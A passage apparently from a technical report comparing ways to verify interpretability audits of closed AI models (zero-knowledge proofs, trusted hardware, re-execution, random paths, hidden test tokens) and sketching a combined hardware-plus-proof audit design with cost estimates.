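Overhead in the table is relative to an ordinary run unless the entry gives a time.

| Method | What readers trust | What others learn | Overhead | Claims that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full zero-knowledge proof | Public software and cryptography | The statement | 72 to 94 for FlashProve | Stated claims about features, probes and ablations on fixed prompts |
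| Zero-knowledge proof of samples | The same, with a limit on undetected errors | The statement | 450 s for a 0.6-billion-parameter model | Which model answered |
| Trusted hardware | The chip maker and the machine's host | The audit program's output | 48 in the prototype, perhaps 5 on GPUs | Anything a program can compute, including searches through all features |
| Re-execution | Someone who holds the weights | The checker sees all the weights | At most about one extra run | Any claim, including exploratory findings |
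| Random path | That a dishonest developer would run a different model | Some weights and activations | Milliseconds | Which model ran |
| Hidden test tokens | Whoever prepared the correct outputs | The weights are already public | About 1/15 of the time for an earlier zero-knowledge proof | Which public model ran |

### Exploring on hardware and proving the headline claim

Trusted hardware is good at exploration, and a zero-knowledge proof gives the strongest evidence for a single stated claim. An audit could use both:

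1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and loads them into trusted hardware, where the program checks that they match.
2. The auditor's code searches many transcripts and outputs a short list of features worth testing. A list of 20 features from a dictionary of a million carries at most about 400 bits, far too few to reveal the weights.
3. The auditor registers a claim about each feature, and an outside source supplies new prompts.
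4. The developer proves the results in zero knowledge.

This design is inferred from the separate methods rather than taken from a published proposal. The closest proposals combine other methods. Anchuri and colleagues would add a zero-knowledge proof to their random path, and Pal and colleagues suggest a one-time proof that the outputs for their test tokens are correct.

The combination would make broad searches much cheaper. If protected GPUs reach an overhead of 5, ablating each of a million features on 1,000 prompts would cost roughly $450,000 instead of $6.5 million. The developer would then prove only the most important ablations, at about $13 each.

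The same hardware could also test whether a closed model's features survive conversion to an integer model. The processor would sign the result, so readers would not have to trust the developer to report it accurately.

A forged search report could not get a false claim through the final step, because the developer would still have to prove the claim. The developer could therefore host the machine itself and keep the weights in its own building. But the developer could then tamper with the search to keep the most worrying features off the list. The later proofs would not reveal the omission, so trusting a search that finds nothing requires trusting both the hardware and its host.
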